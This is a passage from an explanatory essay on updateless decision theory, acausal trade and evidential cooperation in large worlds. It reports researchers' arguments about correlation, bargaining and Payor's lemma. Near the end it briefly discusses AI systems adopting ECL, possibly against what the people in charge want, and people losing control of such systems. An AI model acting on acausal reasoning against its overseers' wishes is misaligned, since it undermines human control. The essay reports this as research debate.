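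The conditions on beliefs matter most when the other side is hostile. A player must expect the others not to treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. If an opponent's program responds to her clause by making tougher demands, she may lose more from those demands than she saves by avoiding clashes. The theorem also doesn't determine which efficient outcome the players will reach. Distant agents would have to predict each other's clauses as well as demands, because they can't read each other's code. Even so, Soto mentions safe Pareto improvements as something an AI system could probably learn about without weakening its position. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on them in April 2026.

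### Values that refer to oneself

These proposals change how an agent uses information but not her values. Some agents also have a reason to change their values. Values are *indexical* if they depend on who or where their holder is, as when someone cares about her own comfort because it is hers.

Suppose a woman who cares only about herself knows that she will be split overnight into two copies, one waking in a left-hand room and the other in a right-hand room. In the morning, the left-hand copy can either take $10 for herself or send $100 to the right-hand copy. The evening before, the woman thinks she is equally likely to wake as either copy, so she values a policy of sending at ½ × $100 = $50 and a policy of taking at ½ × $10 = $5. But once the left-hand copy learns which one she is, she takes the $10, because she still cares only about herself. The woman can prevent this by changing her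 values in the evening so that each copy will care about both.

UDT avoids the conflict because its utility function is defined over the histories of whole worlds, which don't mark anyone as "me". It therefore applies to agents without indexical values, but most people seem to have such values. UDT doesn't explain how these people should turn their values into preferences about worlds, and Armstrong's treatment of Sleeping Beauty also left that choice open.

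The timing of the change also matters. If the woman alters her values this evening, she has a selfish reason to include the copies who will wake tomorrow. She has no such reason to include a copy made yesterday, since she already knows she isn't that copy. So two people who start with the same values could end up with different ones because they made the change on different days. If she instead reasoned from a point before she knew which person she would be, she might come to care about everyone, which is the kind of universal bargain Armstrong excluded from his account of acausal trade.

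## Whether the theory is ready to guide action, 2017 to 2026

Indexical values come first on a list of open problems that Wei Dai, who devised UDT, published in 2023. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he wasn't sure UDT was even on the right track, and he listed seven difficulties:

1. UDT assumes that agents have no indexical values, but people seem to have them.
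2. Commitment races also happen in logical time, and it isn't clear how to make logical updatelessness work.
3. UDT turns disputes about anthropic reasoning, such as the one over Sleeping Beauty, into differences of preference, but doesn't explain where the preferences come from.
4. A few CDT agents can do better than the TDT or UDT agents around them.
5. Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
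6. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code, which people don't.
7. Nobody knows how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of these and called most of them "wide open".

Stuart Armstrong ended his 2017 series on acausal trade cautiously. He had expected subtle theoretical problems but found mostly practical ones. An agent has to guess which other agents exist, whether their values and ideas of fairness are compatible with its own, and whether someone deliberately designed them not to trade. He thought a lot of trade might happen anyway, but probably only if the number of potential partners is absurdly high.

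The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the research on ECL, says the subject is "not currently one of our research priorities" but gives no reason.

People who call the theory unready may mean that the idea is false, that nobody can yet work out what it recommends, or that acting on it now could do harm. Someone can believe any one of these without the others. Dai's list, for example, gives reasons to doubt that anyone can apply UDT to distant strangers, but it's hardly an argument against cooperating with a perfect copy.

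### Whether the idea is mistaken

Causal decision theorists reject ECL because an agent's choice has no effect on distant agents. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, who favour more work on ECL, reply to this objection and others in *ECL potential objections and FAQ* (2024). They claim that nobody should be very confident in CDT, but not that they have refuted it.

One of their cases comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent must take one of two bets on P, the statement that the past already determined she would take Bet 2.

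| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Bet 1** | 10 | −1 |
| **Take Bet 2** | 1 | −10 |

She can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, so CDT seems to recommend it. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses 1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins 1. Some philosophers have amended CDT to handle the case, and others question whether it is a genuine decision problem.

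In another case, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them but would much rather live among them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT, he should arguably press it. One reader replied that pressing a button they had good reason to press wouldn't make them think they were a psychopath. That may be true of the reader, but the reply rejects the premise that pressing the button is strong evidence of being a psychopath.

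An agent who leans towards CDT might still cooperate as a hedge. William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that the stakes are much higher if EDT is right, because an agent's choice then bears on the choices of many others. Suppose cooperating loses her 1 unit if CDT is right and gains her 1,000 if EDT is right. If she gives EDT a probability of only 1%, her expected gain from cooperating is 10 − 0.99 = 9.01. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with this wager for someone who is almost certain of CDT. It resembles a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines the decision.

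They don't think weak correlations raise the same worry. Suppose an agent has one chance in a thousand of influencing each of a million others, where "influencing" means only that her choice is evidence about theirs. If the chances are independent, she can be almost certain of influencing between 900 and 1,100 agents. If they are perfectly correlated, she has a 99.9% chance of influencing nobody and a 0.1% chance of influencing everybody. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, but only in the second does it depend on a small chance of a very large effect.

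Another objection is that an agent may have acausal effects she can't foresee, possibly bad enough to outweigh the good ones. Nguyen and Aldred answer that she would have such effects whether or not she took part in ECL. They give a similar answer to an objection about infinite universes. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain $1, the total is infinite, and on the usual arithmetic it is no larger if each gains $2, so cooperating seems to achieve nothing. But the same problem arises for ordinary causal choices, and several theories of infinite value rank gaining $2 each above gaining $1 each.

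These replies won't matter to someone who doesn't care about distant events, since that person can accept all the reasoning and still have no reason to act on it. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* (2024), an introduction to ECL by the same pair, suggested that this indifference explains much of the scepticism. The response was that it would limit ECL's practical importance.

### Who correlates with whom

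Among people who accept the reasoning, the main dispute is about which agents' choices are evidence about which other agents' choices. A model in Nguyen and Aldred's introduction makes the disagreement fairly precise. It has a million agents, and 10,000 of them, including the one deciding, share the same values. Each agent can keep $1 for her own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among all million. Her choice makes each of the others who share her values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose as she does, and everyone else 0.1 points more likely. The table shows how much extra money she can expect to go towards her values.

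| Source | If she keeps $1 | If she shares $3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Her own choice** | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| **Others who share her values** | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| **Agents with other values** | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Sharing is better here, and would still be better, by about $15 to $11, if both correlations were half as strong. But sharing is no longer worthwhile once her influence on those who share her values is about three times her influence on everyone else. With so many agents, the case for ECL can fail if the correlations are too uneven, though weak correlations alone do it little harm.

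DiGiovanni suspects that they are lopsided. In the example above, if the ratio were ten to one instead of two to one, sharing would be worth less than $7. He doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, he said that it basically held up, but that he didn't consider the subject very important compared with others people there could be thinking about.

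Jim Buhler had reached a similar conclusion in a June 2023 piece. He argued that when two agents reason alike, it is usually because they share an origin, as with two animals that look and behave exactly alike. Convergence from separate origins is less common. The genes and experiences that make two agents reason alike probably also shape their values, so the agents who correlate with a person are not a representative sample of everyone who accepts ECL. Most of them either roughly share her values already or have values she can hardly predict.

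Buhler also thinks correlation is fragile. Two agents who accept EDT may process evidence differently or have seen different evidence. Alice, in his example, might react differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who told her about it. If she plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, her choice is surely better evidence about what she would have done before lunch than about what a stranger elsewhere in the universe will do, even one who accepts the same decision theory.

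Buhler accepts ECL completely in theory, but he thinks that in practice Alice should assume it makes no difference to which causes she supports unless she can find out what her counterparts value, how common each set of values is, and which acts would help. Simulating them well enough could take more resources than she stands to gain. If she acts on a poor guess, she may make sacrifices for agents whose choices have nothing to do with hers. He later posted the piece with a warning that it didn't necessarily reflect his current views, and said DiGiovanni had made the same case better.

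The fragility of correlation doesn't by itself support Buhler's conclusion. If a change of mood can break the correlation between Alice and her earlier self, it also weakens her correlation with people who share her values, so the ratio may not change much. The argument from shared origin is more serious because it bears directly on the ratio, but nobody has quantified it. For simplicity, Buhler also treats two decisions as either linked or not, whereas the case for ECL depends on adding up many weak links.

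Nguyen and Aldred expect agents' reasoning to converge to some extent, either because there is a correct way to reason or because successful agents tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Nguyen thinks people influence agents with different values enough for ECL to matter, though both acknowledge that the size of the ratio is highly contested. They suggest relying on broad guesses about what others want, such as that agents who think about ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer.

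They also point out a trade-off. A superintelligent AI with alien goals might be able to do the most for human values, but people may have hardly any influence on it. People probably have much more influence on near-copies of themselves, who have less power and already share most of their values.

### Estimating a correlation

Nobody has a way to measure these correlations. For two programs that can read each other's code, finding the link between their outputs is at least a well-defined mathematical problem. Dai notes in the list that people can't pose that problem about themselves. DiGiovanni goes further and questions whether it makes sense to regard oneself as an algorithm in addition to the particular physical person making the choice.

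A person who follows EDT needs only conditional probabilities, not source code, but past behaviour is a poor guide to those probabilities. Suppose two agents have made the same choice as each other in about 90% of the prisoner's dilemmas they have faced. Their choices might be closely linked, or each agent might independently cooperate 95% of the time, which would make them agree 90.5% of the time. If they are independent, neither's choice is evidence about the other's.

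The correlation must also hold when she relies on it. A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ imagined two agents who are alike except that only one practises ECL. The ECL agent's decision to cooperate because they are alike may itself make them differ. She therefore has to ask whether her current reasoning will reach the same conclusion as the other agent's. The commenter thought that answering this might not differ much from the explicit modelling in acausal trade.

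Soto, who criticised the hopes people placed in updatelessness, argues that estimates of correlation are partly subjective. Two agents can check their beliefs about theorems and should come to agree on them over time. But an agent gets no feedback on acts it never takes, such as sending the prize in the case of the technician's program. Two agents may therefore agree about all the mathematics they can check and still disagree about what would follow from those acts.

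In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating with a similar player has the higher expected payoff if the chance that both make the same choice is above 0.75. Suppose Alice estimates this chance at 0.8 and Bob at 0.7. She expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, and he expects the reverse. Alice therefore cooperates and gets 0, while Bob defects and gets 3.

In Soto's example, Alice considers making a commitment because she hopes Bob will make it too. Using her methods for predicting Bob, she concludes that he would react badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob, using his own methods for predicting himself, had concluded that he would reciprocate. They miss the chance to cooperate, and neither gets feedback that might prevent this from happening again.

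Even if Alice and Bob could talk, it might not help. If Alice promises to cooperate provided that Bob says a certain word, Bob learns that her program produces that sentence. He must still judge what the program would do if he said the word, and his way of judging may differ from hers. They could instead rewrite themselves to cooperate if they can prove the other will, as FairBots do, but each would first have to predict how the other would respond to the rewriting.

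Soto is still mildly optimistic. Agents that become good at predicting mathematics may converge on similar methods, which also shape their beliefs about choices that nobody makes. He guesses there is about a 20% chance that superintelligent agents, which would be far more capable than people, would fail to coordinate because their methods had not converged. This assumes that they want only to coordinate, and it leaves commitment races aside. He notes that researchers already have different intuitions about how strongly different kinds of agents correlate, and no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

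### Different options

Distant agents also have more options than "cooperate" and "defect". Nguyen and Aldred describe a partner who can spend $1 to give us $10, give us $1 at no cost to himself, or give us nothing. If he spends the $1, we may disagree about what we owe him. We might regard the free $1 as his normal behaviour and value the favour at $9, while he regards giving nothing as normal and values it at $10.

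The two of them know of unpublished work arguing that differences in options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. They think these differences only reduce its value, because all the agents face the same choice of whether to commit to doing their best for the combined values of everyone who takes part. One agent might keep that commitment by building something and another by leaving something alone. A commenter wasn't convinced by this assumption of a shared choice, but called it a huge crux and was puzzled that advocates of ECL hadn't emphasised it more. Even if the commitment is similar for everyone, each agent may still face all the bargaining problems described earlier, including how to weight the different values.

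In *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Finnveden addresses the same difficulty by asking which acts count as analogous when agents face very different decisions. He applies his answer to a series of examples and derives a formula for when two groups can make a deal that benefits both.

Influence may also run in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. Nguyen and Aldred believe that Alice should help Charlie. This seems right if all three follow the rule "help whoever influences you". If Alice follows it, Bob is more likely to follow it too, and he would then help Alice, since she is the one who influences him.

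### Norms in place of trades

Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, thinks acausal trade looks stranger than it is because people usually picture two civilisations simulating each other and striking a private bargain. He argued in 2023 that the two would do better to reason about what civilisations in general could agree to, because many others would then have a reason to reward them and they wouldn't need to run simulations.

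He supports this with Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be a statement such as "these civilisations support the norm", and let □x mean that x has a proof. According to the lemma, if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then so is x. The proof is short:

1. x → (□x → x) is true in ordinary logic, whatever x is.
2. Since step 1 has a proof, any proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x. So □x → □(□x → x).
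3. We assumed that □(□x → x) → x. Together with step 2, this gives □x → x.
4. We have now proved □x → x, so □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, x.

Civilisations can therefore support a norm based on an argument about one another's support, without an infinite regress. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't need a sentence that refers to its own provability.

Critch expects the shared norms to be mostly familiar. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. By the same norm, aliens should get our consent in some fashion before they visit. Anyone can notice physical boundaries, so a civilisation thinking about such a norm can easily imagine that many others have thought of it too. Critch believes moral philosophers have been doing roughly this kind of reasoning for a long time.

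However, Payor's lemma applies to any statement that satisfies its assumption, so it doesn't favour consent over a norm of making paperclips. The choice of norm depends on Critch's argument about boundaries, and he left most of that argument for later.

Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms when each could work out its ultimate values and then merge them with everyone else's into one utility function. He added that most of the agents might be AI systems that other civilisations had created by accident, whose values are even harder to guess. Critch replied that merging already requires rules about boundaries, because the parties have to decide whether to add their utilities or multiply their gains, and how to deal with a party that exaggerates its preferences to gain more. This is a good answer to the suggestion that merging is simpler, but civilisations might still agree on rules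 for merging that have little in common with human morality.

Critch thinks that even if he is right, most people's priorities should change little. He expects these norms to slightly strengthen the case for ordinary virtues such as honesty and nonviolence, and he doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey the norms.

### Whether to prepare now

Nguyen and Aldred agree that people should leave most of the details to the future. For now, they recommend actions that many kinds of agents would welcome, such as taking a more pluralistic view of morality and making advanced AI systems cooperative. Finnveden lists possible practical consequences in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). Nguyen and Aldred think the main one is that people should try hard to ensure that powerful AI systems built on Earth practise ECL, whether or not they share human goals.

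They don't regard this as putting the matter off, because a civilisation that makes the attempt joins the group of civilisations that try to cooperate, and even if it fails, it may benefit from those that succeed. The attempt has to be genuine, because a half-hearted one would be evidence that similar civilisations are making half-hearted attempts too.

Some of this may have to happen early. People could lose control of an AI system before anyone has taught it to consider ECL. The people in charge of an obedient system might not want it to consider ECL, or the system might start making serious mistakes when it thinks about distant agents. People might also need to make commitments soon, if their influence on others declines as they learn more. Committing early is the riskiest of these suggestions, because early commitments can easily clash.

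In a 2024 comment on the FAQ, Dai doubted that anyone would solve decision theory well enough, in the time available, to be comfortable building a chosen theory into AI systems and letting them use it for decisions this important. He preferred to make the systems competent at philosophy and let them work out the right theory before they act. Nguyen agreed with much of this. She said the lack of exciting proposals was partly why she hadn't devoted herself fully to the subject, though she also cited her own lack of technical expertise.

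Acting early could also do harm. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that work on ECL might reduce the chance of getting AI systems to share human goals, and Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse. Several people told Critch that thinking about acausal trade had damaged the mental health of someone they knew. He blames stories that dwell on the worst trades imaginable, and doesn't believe the subject contains any powerful dangerous ideas that survive careful thought.

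The case for urgency is also in tension with the case for correlation. Nguyen and Aldred say that preparation is most plausibly urgent if future people and AI systems aren't bound to reach the same conclusions about decision theory regardless of what anyone does now. But they expect distant agents to correlate with us because reasoning tends to converge. Both could be true if reasoning converges enough to link some civilisations but not enough to guarantee that ours will be among them, though nobody has shown that the degree of convergence falls within that range.
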